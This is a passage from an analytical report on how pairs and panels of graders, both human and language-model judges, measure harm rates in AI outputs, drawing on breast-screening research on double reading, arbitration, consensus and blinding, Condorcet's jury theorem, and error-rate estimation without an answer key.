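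In general, the share of harmful outputs that both graders miss is (1 − average s)² plus the variance of s across outputs, which cannot be calculated from average sensitivity alone. In the example, the share is 0.04 + 0.15² = 0.0625, or 3.1 outputs in 50.

Graders also share false alarms, which can distort the harm rate more. Suppose 95 of the 950 harmless outputs look harmful at a glance, such as a villain's speech or a chemistry lesson, and each grader flags 32% of them but only 2% of the other 855. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but arbitration now labels 24 harmless outputs as harmful instead of 7, and the reported harm rate is 6.7% instead of 5.2%. An outside observer would see nothing wrong, and the graders even disagree on fewer outputs than before, about 89 instead of 106.

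Screening records suggest that real misses overlap much more than in this invented example. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) reports, for three countries, how many cancers the average reader flagged and how many at least one reader in a pair flagged. The middle column below shows the result of applying the either-positive formula to the single-reader figure.

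| Programme | One reader | Either reader, if independent | Either reader, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 63.0% | 86% | 70.3% |
| England | 78.2% | 95% | 83.0% |
| Norway | 70.2% | 91% | 81.6% |

In England, both readers passed 17% of the cancers, more than three times the 5% expected if their errors were independent. The gap is probably due in part to interval cancers that were invisible on the original images. Some second readers may also have seen the first reader's decision and followed it; Gommers and colleagues did not know which ones could see it. Still, it is unrealistic to expect a second grader with 80% sensitivity to find 80% of what the first one missed, which is what the independence formula implies.

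Gommers and colleagues modelled the overlap much as above, but with a continuous scale of difficulty. Each reader's chance of flagging a case depends on the sum of a reader term and a case term, and the case terms follow a bell curve. Individual error rates are not enough to estimate how widely difficulty varies, so they also fitted the model to the rates at which pairs of readers disagreed.

The way graders are paired affects how many harmful outputs they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Under the either-positive rule, a grader with 90% sensitivity and one with 70% together catch 97% of harmful outputs if they err independently. Two 90% graders would catch 99% and two 70% graders 91%, an average of 95%. Mixed pairs therefore catch more, but by the same arithmetic, pairing graders with different false-positive rates also raises more false alarms. In simulations of cancer screening,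 pairing readers with similar false-positive rates reduced false alarms before arbitration by 3% to 5% compared with random pairing, without significantly reducing the number of cancers detected. That gain is modest, and a lab would need good estimates of its graders' error rates to achieve it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for adding more graders is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet gave in 1785. As *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being correct, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters are correct independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches 1.

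To see why, suppose two people join a panel with an odd number of members. They can change the outcome only if the panel had split by a single vote and both side with the minority. When the panel has split this way, we can treat one existing member as having cast the deciding vote, which was right with probability p. The newcomers then correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half.

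If each voter is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2% and a panel of nine 98.0%. Gottlieb and Hussain point out that the third voter brings the largest improvement, and that the gain is greatest when individual voters are right 70% to 80% of the time.

The first premise is usually called competence. When p is below one half, the same proof shows that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If graders catch only 40% of some type of harmful output, such as refusals that reveal part of the answer, then arbitration among three of them catches 35%. Competence has to hold separately for harmful and harmless outputs, because a grader can be accurate overall and still miss the harmful ones. A grader who passes everything is 95% accurate when 5% of outputs are harmful, but three such graders will never find a harmful output.

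Independence can also fail among graders who never speak to each other. They may share the same rubric, training and text, and anything that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's premise holds only if the votes have no shared influence that comes after the truth. In most courtrooms and expert panels, the body of evidence is such an influence. If a tumour doesn't show on an X-ray, a hundred radiologists reading that X-ray will not find it. Likewise, a hundred graders without chemistry training may all pass a recipe that would work.

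Considering outputs of one difficulty at a time brings errors closer to the independence the theorem requires, but *Jury Theorems* points out that it also puts the competence premise at risk. The more finely we divide the cases, the more likely we are to isolate a group so misleading that most voters get it wrong. Each premise is plausible under some description of the task, but they are rarely both plausible under the same description.

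Panels of language models show how much this can matter. When voters' errors have an average correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent voters that k of them are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to nearly six independent votes on the same items. This comparison favours people because the answer key was itself a human vote, but it also suggests that human panels provide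 substantially fewer independent votes than they have members.

The data in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) include 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences. On these pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Together, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

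Shared errors also distort statistical tests. A lab that treats three votes on one output as three observations will think it has more evidence than it does. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that pooled the votes found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each item once did not.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

All these formulas require s and f, which labs rarely know. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answer is unavailable. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, but their method has since become a standard way to combine labels from several annotators, and it can also be applied to harm grades.

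1. Give each output a provisional probability of harm, such as the share of its graders who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate each grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate and the overall harm rate.
3. Recalculate each output's probability of harm from its grades, giving more weight to graders who now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

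Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. With a harm rate of 5% and graders like those in the main example, the probability that an output is harmful, the first grader flags it and the second passes it is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.008. The probability that an output is harmless and gets the same two grades is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.045. If an output gets these grades, the probability that it is harmful is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.045), or about 15%.

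Two graders do not provide enough data to estimate the method's five unknowns, which are the harm rate and two error rates for each grader. Their grades yield four counts (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags), but only three are free to vary because the total is known. Three graders who label everything supply seven free counts for seven unknowns. If the third grader sees only the disputes, as in ordinary arbitration, there are only five free counts. Without further assumptions, the third grader would also have to label some of the outputs on which the first two agreed.

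More seriously, the method infers accuracy from agreement, and it assumes that graders err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose three graders label every output in the example with 25 obvious and 25 subtle harmful outputs, and their false alarms remain independent. With unlimited data, the method would count some of the subtle harmful outputs as harmless, and so estimate the graders' sensitivity at 86% instead of 80% and the harm rate at 4.5% instead of 5%. If the graders also share false alarms, as in the example with 95 harmless outputs that look bad, the method overestimates the harm rate at 7.6%. In both cases the fitted model exactly reproduces the expected numbers of outputs with no, one, two and three flags, so the lab could not detect the error from the grades alone.

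Kohli tried the method on the nine language models. On the main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset (89.5% versus 88.7%) and almost the same on two more.

Medical statisticians face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive answer. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe the disease is, and that ignoring this can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. This is similar to the example of obvious and subtle cases. Newer models allow errors to be correlated. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested one family of these models on simulated data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, and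 *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes another for automated judges.

But someone has to decide which correlations to allow, and Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) observe in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers often can't tell whether these correlations exist. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure accuracy and shared mistakes directly. Trusted labels for harm would have to come from people whose judgement the lab has better reason to trust than its graders', and these people may share some of the graders' blind spots.

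### Choosing when to flag

Even a reliable probability of harm doesn't settle the label, because someone still has to decide how high is high enough. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let q be the probability that the output is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and passing it has an expected cost of qM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − q)F is less than qM, which rearranges to

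q > F / (F + M)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient, and *The threshold model revisited* credits the classic medical version to Pauker and Kassirer. One can also use the formula to work backwards from someone's threshold to how they weigh the two errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

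Choosing a rule for combining grades also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the main example, a disputed output has a 15% probability of harm. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a lab without an arbitrator should pass every disputed output, which amounts to the both-positive rule. The either-positive rule is better only if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. In the English screening records that Quinn and colleagues studied, about 5% of disputed cases at later visits turned out to be cancer, so recalling all of them would make sense only if a missed cancer were at least 19 times as bad as a needless recall.

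Arbitration depends much less on the exact weights given to misses and false alarms. If the third grader sides with the one who flagged the output, the probability that the output is harmful rises to 74%. If not, it falls to 3.6%. The majority decision therefore has the lower expected loss whenever a miss is weighted between about a third and 27 times as heavily as a false alarm. When graders share both misses and false alarms, as in the earlier example, the range shrinks to between 1.4 and 15 times. These figures leave out the arbitrator's time.

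The consequences of a wrong grade also vary from one output to the next. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of credit card fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. By the same logic, a lab could flag a possible weapons recipe at a much lower probability of harm than it would require for a possible insult.

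A low threshold makes sense for deciding what to do about a single output, such as whether to send it to the team that builds safeguards, but it is a poor way to count harmful outputs. In the main example, a lab that flagged everything with at least a 10% probability of harm would flag every disputed output and report a rate of 14.1%. Adding up the probabilities avoids this overcount. The 34 outputs that both graders flagged contribute 32 expected harmful outputs, the 106 disputed ones contribute 16, and the 859 that both passed contribute 2. The total of 50 matches the true number, provided that the lab has the right error rates and the graders' errors are independent.

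## Screening records on arbitration and consensus

Labs can only guess how accurately an arbitrator will settle disputes, but breast screening programmes can estimate it from their records of well over 100,000 disputed mammograms and many cancers found later. In these records, adjudication spares many healthy women a recall but misses some cancers. The records are much less useful for choosing between one arbitrator and a group.

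### Recalls and detected cancers

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The recall rate depended heavily on whose decision counted.

| Decision rule | Women recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
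| Two readers with adjudication | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The second reader wanted to recall 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed. Adjudication then removed 16,994 recalls, so the programme recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have. Only the second reader had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected.

The gain over single reading is probably somewhat smaller than 627. If the first reader flagged a cancer and the adjudicators dismissed it, the woman was not recalled and her cancer is not among the 7,055, although the first reader alone would have caught it. The 16,994 removed recalls may also include some that both readers had agreed on, since Cooper and colleagues report that some centres in the same trial reviewed those too.

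Cancers that only the second reader flagged tended to be less advanced. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for other invasive cancers. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of the cancers only the second reader flagged, compared with 22.0% of the rest. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* quotes the researchers' concern that finding more DCIS may add to overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. A lab might likewise find that outputs flagged by only one grader are milder on average. If so, its harm rate would count a borderline insult the same as a working recipe for a weapon.

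Adjudication doesn't always produce fewer recalls than a single reader. The European Commission's guideline panel pooled four studies and estimated that double reading with arbitration or consensus raised recalls by 8%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to an 18% rise. The result was clearer for cancer detection, which rose from 460 to 497 per 100,000 women across seven studies.

Norwegian readers send many more cases to adjudication. They score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (probably cancer), and a score of 2, "probably benign", is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (Hofvind, Geller and colleagues, 2009) covers 1,033,870 screens. One reader gave a 1 and the other a 2 or higher in 54,447 of them (5.3%), and both gave a 2 or higher in another 21,928 (2.1%).

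The meetings dismissed two-thirds of the disputed cases and 18% of the agreed ones, which brought the recall rate down to 3.5%, compared with 7.4% under the either-positive rule. But the disputed cases produced 1,326 of the 5,611 cancers that screening detected (23.6%), and a programme that recalled women only when both readers agreed would have missed them. Among women recalled after the meetings, cancer was found in 7% of those whose readers had disagreed and 24% of those whose readers had agreed.

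Irish readers use a five-point scale too, but only the top three categories count as a vote for recall, and disputes are rarer. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes Healy and colleagues' study of 187,333 screens at a Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014. The readers disagreed on 1.3% of the screens, and a panel of three to five radiologists reviewed these cases at regular meetings, sometimes with one of the original readers present. The panel referred 40% of them for further tests, and these women accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed. Radiology Business reports that the radiologists missed only eight interval cancers, but the centre documented such cancers poorly, so the true number could be higher.

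A consensus discussion changes little if one reader can still insist on referral. In a Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, which followed eight radiologists, the two readers discussed each disputed case, and the woman was referred if either still thought it necessary. This produced 1,448 referrals from 106,093 screens and detected 528 cancers. Referring every disputed case without discussion would have produced 25 more referrals and detected two more cancers. The second readers could also see the first opinion, which probably prevented some disputes.

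### Cancers dismissed at adjudication

Estimates of how many cancers adjudicators dismiss depend on how long and how thoroughly researchers look for them. The lowest comes from Norwich. *Consensus approach to discrepancies arising from independent double reading of screening mammograms* (Hiscock and Hurst, 2008) reports three false negatives among 2,264 cases that consensus had returned to routine screening. Hiscock and Hurst searched only among cancers diagnosed between screening rounds and checked whether each tumour was at the site the readers had discussed.

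Hofvind and colleagues counted 117 interval cancers among the 40,312 screens that Norwegian meetings dismissed, or about one in 345. A later Norwegian study of 487,118 women, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022), also counted cancers found at the next screening round. Of 27,008 women whose disputed screens the meetings had dismissed, 340 were diagnosed with cancer within two years, or one in 79. Only 97 of these were interval cancers. The next screen found the other 243, which a study that counted only interval cancers would have missed.

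The later Norwegian figures are detailed enough to estimate how accurately the meetings settled disputes.

| Disputed screens | Cancer found at recall or within two years | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 697 | 8,113 | 8,810 |
| Dismissed | 340 | 26,668 | 27,008 |
| Total | 1,037 | 34,781 | 35,818 |

The meetings recalled 697 of the 1,037 women with cancer (67%) and 8,113 of the 34,781 without (23%). The 67% probably understates how well the meetings identified cancer, because some of the 340 later tumours will have been invisible, absent or somewhere else in the breast at the time. An earlier Norwegian review covered interval cancers in women whom the programme had recalled and cleared, and traced only 43% of those cancers to the finding that had prompted the recall. If only the 97 interval cancers count as misses, the meetings caught 88%. But about a fifth of the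 women in the study had no follow-up screen, so some cancers may be missing from the table.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, arbitration by an equally accurate third grader gave a harm rate of 5.2%. If the arbitrator instead has these rates, flagging 67% of disputed harmful outputs and 23% of disputed harmless ones, the harm rate is 6.6%, because false alarms rise from 7 to 23. Disputed cases are harder than average, so an arbitrator will probably judge them less accurately than graders judge other cases. Screening adjudicators may also uphold doubtful flags more readily than a lab's arbitrator would, because a recall is only provisional.

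*Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that avoids much of the uncertainty about follow-up. Three screening units recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so all these women had further tests. A third radiologist who did not know the test results later reviewed the disputed mammograms and decided whether he or she would have recalled each woman. The study covered 84,927 screens, and the units alternated each month between blinded and non-blinded second reading.

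In the blinded months, disputed cases made up 57.2% of recalls (830 of 1,452) but about 2% of all screens. In their review, Hackney and colleagues misreport the 57.2% as a share of all cases, which makes disputes seem nearly thirty times as common as they were.

Arbitration in those months would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and raised the share of recalled women with cancer from 22.3% to 31.2%. It would also have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%, a statistically significant fall. The number of cancers detected would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 per 1,000 women, which was not statistically significant. Both falls reflect the same missed cancers, but the detection rate is calculated over all the women screened, including tens of thousands of healthy women, so a reader who looked only at that rate could conclude that arbitration had done no harm.

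In a second analysis, the Dutch team arbitrated only the disputed recalls in the category for mammograms that need more imaging before a radiologist can judge them. The recall rate fell to 2.8%. Sensitivity fell to 81.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Compared with the first analysis, the recall rate fell half as much and sensitivity fell a little over a quarter as much. A lab could try something similar by asking graders how sure they are and letting an arbitrator overrule only the flags they were unsure about.

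Dutch arbitration would have missed more cancers per dismissal than the Norwegian meetings did, partly because Dutch readers flag fewer women and their flags are more often correct. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, found that 82 (13%) of the 612 Dutch women recalled only by the second radiologist had cancer at two-year follow-up. In England, the second reader's 11,562 extra flags led to 627 detected cancers (5%), although adjudicators dismissed some of those women before they could be tested. The Dutch third reader also knew that the decisions would not affect patients, and it is unclear whether this led to more dismissals or fewer.

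These studies can be used to compare adjudication with the either-positive rule, which recalls every disputed case. The Norwegian meetings spared about 78 women a needless recall for each woman they dismissed who was diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the Dutch simulation, adjudication spared about 16 for each cancer missed. The either-positive rule would therefore be the better policy in Norway only if a missed cancer were at least about 78 times as bad as a needless recall, compared with about 16 times in the Netherlands. A value between these two could justify adjudication in Norway and the either-positive rule in the Netherlands.

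A flag is still informative after consensus dismisses it. Martiniussen and colleagues found that women dismissed at consensus had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screen, compared with women whom both readers had passed. The invasive interval cancers after dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% of those with data had spread to the lymph nodes. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering dismissed women an extra screen after a year, though this would mean more work and more false alarms. A lab can record overruled flags with much less effort, and it would be sensible to check those outputs first for missed harm.

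### One arbitrator or a group

Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found none that compared the accuracy of a single third reader with that of a group. They also found no evidence for the assumption in some publications that panels miss fewer cancers. Only five of the studies were prospective and mainly about arbitration or consensus. The others covered topics such as new imaging equipment and mentioned disputes in passing.

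Two of the studies nevertheless compare arbitration with consensus, and their results conflict. Blanks and colleagues (1998) compared 87 British screening units that used various reading methods. At repeat screens, units with arbitration recalled 4.0% of women and units with consensus recalled 3.1%. The arbitration units also found 1.10 times the expected number of invasive cancers, compared with 0.98 times for the consensus units. The gap was wider for small invasive cancers (1.18 versus 1.00), but at first screens detection was almost the same (1.28 versus 1.26).

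In the Dutch experiment by Groenewoud and colleagues (2007), consensus led to more referrals than arbitration (73.8% compared with 52.7%, apparently of disputed readings). The radiologists read a test set of 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They knew that their answers would not affect any patient, and the high share of cancers could easily change how readers judge ambiguous findings.

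The word "consensus" may also have meant different things. Blanks and colleagues used it for units that recalled a woman only if both readers agreed, so a reader who held out against recall would prevail. In Duijm and colleagues' study, a reader who held out for recall prevailed. Both rules are called consensus, but they push the recall rate in opposite directions. A lab that reports "disagreements were resolved by discussion" also leaves out which view prevails if the disagreement persists.

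Comparing adjudicators' decisions across programmes doesn't show an advantage for either arbitration or consensus. The table below uses the Norwegian and Irish studies above and three others from Hackney and colleagues' review: Jenkins and colleagues' audit of the East Midlands, Cornford and colleagues' study of a British unit, and Shaw and colleagues' earlier Irish study.

| Programme | Who settled disputes | Disputed share of screens | Share of disputed cases recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
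|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2006–2017 | Two readers, with a third if needed | 7.4% | 25% | 7.9% |
| Norway, 1996–2005 | Two readers, with a third if needed | 5.3% | 33% | 7.3% |
| East Midlands, 2004–2007 | Third reader | 5% | 27% | 8.3% |
| Dublin, 2010–2014 | Panel of three to five | 1.3% | 40% | Not given |
| British unit, 2002–2003 | Third reader | 1.3% | 50% | 18% |
| Ireland, 2000–2005 | Panel of three to five | 1.0% | 45% | 11.7% |

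In programmes where readers disagreed about 5% or more of screens, adjudicators recalled between a quarter and a third of the women whose screens were disputed, compared with 40% to 50% where readers disagreed about only 1%. Both ranges include single arbitrators and groups. Six programmes are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that the share recalled depends more on how readily the first two readers flag a case than on who adjudicates.

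The European Commission's panel likewise saw no difference in accuracy between arbitration, consensus and a mixture of both. This is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. Of the seven studies the panel pooled for cancer detection, two used consensus, three used arbitration and two combined them, so the panel could have missed even a fairly large difference.

Some programmes have readers discuss their disagreements first and send only the unresolved ones to arbitration. The share that reaches arbitration can vary widely. In a Spanish study by Posso and colleagues, two radiologists disagreed about 2,556 of 57,157 screens. They resolved 98% of these by discussion, and a senior radiologist decided the other 48. In an earlier study by Duijm's team, two Dutch readers resolved 45% of their 332 disputes by discussion. The other 183 went to three further radiologists, who judged them without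 seeing one another's opinions, and a single vote was enough for referral.

That Dutch panel referred 89 of the 183 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 it dismissed, three had a cancer at the disputed site by the next screen two years later. A lab could save much of an arbitrator's time by letting graders discuss their disagreements first. But we can't tell from the Spanish figure whether the radiologists convinced each other or one gave way, and a quick agreement means little if the more junior grader always yields.

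### Why comparisons between centres mislead

Both English datasets come from the CO-OPS trial, which included 46 centres, 13 using a third reader and 33 using a group. The centres chose their own method, so the trial's size doesn't ensure a fair comparison between the two. A centre that can assemble a panel probably differs from one that can't in its size, staff and caseload. Centres also differed in whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision and in whether they reviewed agreed recalls. Any of these differences could affect how many cancers a centre finds.

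The adjudication method can also change how the first two readers behave. A reader who knows that a colleague will review any case flagged by only one reader risks little by flagging a doubtful one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that human readers at two centres differed in sensitivity and specificity because of the centres' different arbitration practices, and that the difference disappeared after arbitration. Comparing the two centres' adjudicators only on disputed cases would therefore mean judging them on different kinds of case.

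Readers' experience also affects how often they disagree. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, studied a Scottish centre where two readers also judge mammograms outside routine screening. Readers disagreed about 0.7% of mammograms in a year with an experienced team, and 2.5% in a later year with more inexperienced readers. If the centre had switched from a third reader to a panel between those years, the panel would have faced over three times as many disputes per mammogram for reasons unrelated to the switch.

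Comparisons within one screening service are limited by small numbers of cases. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 Scottish screens read by 81 pairs of readers, with a third reader settling disagreements. The third reader recalled between 0% and 100% of the women a pair disagreed about, depending on the pair, but the extremes came from pairs with few cases. The third reader's workload was easier to predict. For each fall of 0.1 in a pair's agreement (kappa), about nine more women per 1,000 went to arbitration.

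Incomplete follow-up is another problem, because a method can look safe when nobody has yet traced the women whose cases were dismissed. Only 12 of the 26 studies in Hackney and colleagues' review gave information about interval cancers. In an Italian study by Ciatto and colleagues, a third reader dismissed 741 disputed cases, but the team had follow-up for only 311 of them. Arbitration also took place only when a radiologist was free, so the arbitrated cases were not a consecutive series.

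### What a randomised comparison would need

A fair trial would randomise individual disputed cases within each centre. The first two readers would record their decisions before anyone knew whether a case would go to one arbitrator or a group, so the method couldn't influence what they flagged. The same people would take turns as sole arbitrators and as group members. Otherwise, a group might do better just because its members were more skilled. Both arms would also need the same older images and the same access to the first readers' opinions.

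Every woman would then need follow-up through the next screening round, whether or not the adjudicators recalled her. Reviewers who don't know which method was used would judge whether a later tumour was at the disputed site. The trial would also have to decide in advance what happens if a group can't agree, since that rule alone can raise or lower the recall rate.

Such a trial would have to be large, because few disputed cases are cancers. Suppose one method catches 80% of the cancers in disputed cases and the other 90%. Each arm would need about 200 cancers for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the later Norwegian study, 2.9% of disputed cases had a cancer diagnosis within two years. At that rate, each arm would need about 6,900 disputed cases, which means screening nearly 190,000 women in total. The English trial of reading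 order enrolled over a million, so a national programme could manage this.

A paired design would need fewer cases. One arbitrator and a group would separately judge every disputed mammogram, and the clinic would recall the woman if either chose recall. When they differed, further tests would show which was right. This design would double the work of adjudication, and the clinic would still need follow-up to find the cancers that both dismissed.

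A lab could run the paired version on its own disputed outputs without putting patients at risk. It would learn how much the measured harm rate differs between the two methods and how much staff time each takes. But without an equivalent of the biopsy, it could not tell which method was more accurate.

### Who may arbitrate

Until 2016, the English screening programme's guidance required a doctor to be the third reader or lead the consensus group. Public Health England's guidance now states that the necessary skills don't depend on profession, so specially trained radiographers can arbitrate. Hackney and colleagues link the change to a staff shortage, with a fifth of breast radiologists expected to retire within five years. The new requirements apply to sole arbitrators, and the guidance suggests that the leader of a consensus group might meet them too, especially if inexperienced readers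 take part.

Under the guidance, arbitrators should have two years' experience and a caseload of 5,000 films a year. At least 1,500 of those films should be first readings, so that arbitrators keep practising on cases that no one has yet flagged. They should also work in the clinics that assess recalled women, regularly attend the meetings where specialists discuss these cases, and review interval cancers, including those in women whom a clinic had previously assessed and cleared. The local director of screening must approve each arbitrator and review the results every year.

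A lab could easily copy the caseload and experience thresholds, but these thresholds rest on expert opinion, and the guidance gives no evidence that an arbitrator who reads 5,000 films a year decides disputes better than one who reads 3,000. The emphasis on feedback has a clearer rationale, since someone who never learns the outcome of a decision has little chance to correct a bad habit, but a lab would find feedback the hardest part to reproduce.

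The European recommendation has a stronger basis in research, but it concerns whether to use double reading. The European Commission's panel conditionally recommends, with moderate certainty, double reading with consensus or arbitration over single reading. It does not prefer consensus or arbitration over the other. Of the 20 panel members eligible to vote, 15 said the balance of effects "probably" favoured double reading, and only two said it did so without that qualification.

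The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* offers a simple check for routine monitoring. Cancers that only one reader flagged should make up 5% to 15% of all cancers detected. A figure outside this range may mean that a reader is missing cancers or that adjudicators are dismissing too many. Norway's figure is 23%, so the range may not suit programmes that use other reading procedures. A lab could track the percentage of its final "harmful" labels that only one rater had initially flagged. If that percentage fell sharply after a new arbitrator took over, someone should reread the outputs that the arbitrator had dismissed.

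## Studies of graders who see or discuss each other's opinions

A second reader adds most when they form their opinion independently of the first. In practice, many second readers can see the first decision before they record their own, and many disputes go to a meeting where participants hear each other's views. Both arrangements tend to raise agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

### Seeing the first reader's decision

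Cooper and colleagues used the English trial records to compare blinded and non-blinded second reading among 1,119,191 women from 43 centres, all of which adjudicated disagreements. The screening software has a blinded setting that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", and second readers used this setting for 34.2% of the women. They could still have looked up the opinion in the paper notes, but few would have had time.

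| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader disagrees with a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Final recall rate | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity, with three years' follow-up | 82.4% | 82.6% |

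Second readers were less likely to disagree with a recall when they could see that the first reader had made it. Seeing that the first reader had passed a woman made almost no difference. Among women at their first screen, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that decision. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls but not passes, perhaps because overruling a colleague's suspicion of cancer feels riskier than adding one's own.

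A copied recall can lead to unnecessary tests because it bypasses arbitration. If the second reader disagrees with the first, an adjudicator may well decide that the woman needs no further tests, but if the second reader agrees to recall her, she normally goes straight to the clinic. Assuming that adjudicators upheld every agreed recall, they decided against recall in about three-quarters of the disputed cases in the blinded group. In the non-blinded group, the drop in disagreement from 38.6% to 33.0% amounts to about 2,200 women, and adjudicators would probably have spared about 1,700 of them a recall.

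That would explain the whole gap in final recall rates, which amounts to about 1,440 women. But the first readers also recalled more women in the non-blinded group, and they had no earlier decision to copy. By the same arithmetic, their higher recall rate alone would add about 1,400 recalls. We therefore can't tell from these records how much of the gap is due to blinding.

Cooper and colleagues warn of confounding because 37 of the 43 centres used one method almost exclusively, so comparing the methods largely means comparing the centres. Centres that blinded their readers may have had more experienced staff or served a different population. First readers may also behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision. At the six centres that mixed the methods, the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinding, which is reassuring, though the readers chose whether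 to use it. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding wherever a programme arbitrates disagreements.

The same mechanism would inflate a measured harm rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful, arbitration left about 7 false alarms and gave a harm rate of 5.2%. If the second grader could see the first grade and dropped about 15% of their objections to flags, as the English readers seem to have done, false alarms would rise to about 13 and the harm rate to 5.8%. The graders would also disagree less often, so the lab might well mistake the change for an improvement.

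### Dutch and Scottish evidence

In the Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, every disputed case led to a recall. The study is a better test of blinding because the same units alternated between the two methods each month, so differences between centres can't explain the result.

Based on the share of recalls that Hackney and colleagues report as disputed under each method, 622 of the 1,452 recalls in the blinded months were agreed and 830 were disputed. The non-blinded months, with about as many screens, had 842 agreed recalls and 346 disputed ones. Disputes fell by 484, but agreed recalls rose by only 220. Second readers who could see the first opinion apparently copied some recalls and also did not report some suspicions of their own.

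The Dutch second readers' reluctance to flag a woman whom the first reader had passed led to more missed cancers. Sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the unblinded months, and there were 1.5 and 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens, respectively. Blinding also led to more biopsies that found no cancer. The English second readers showed no such reluctance, possibly because a lone flag in England only sent the woman's images to a colleague, whereas in the Dutch units it sent her to hospital.

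The retrospective arbitration in the same study shows how blinding and arbitration combine.

| Dutch reading method | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, all disputes recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% |
| Not blinded, all disputes recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% |
| Blinded, with arbitration | 2.2% | 76.0% |
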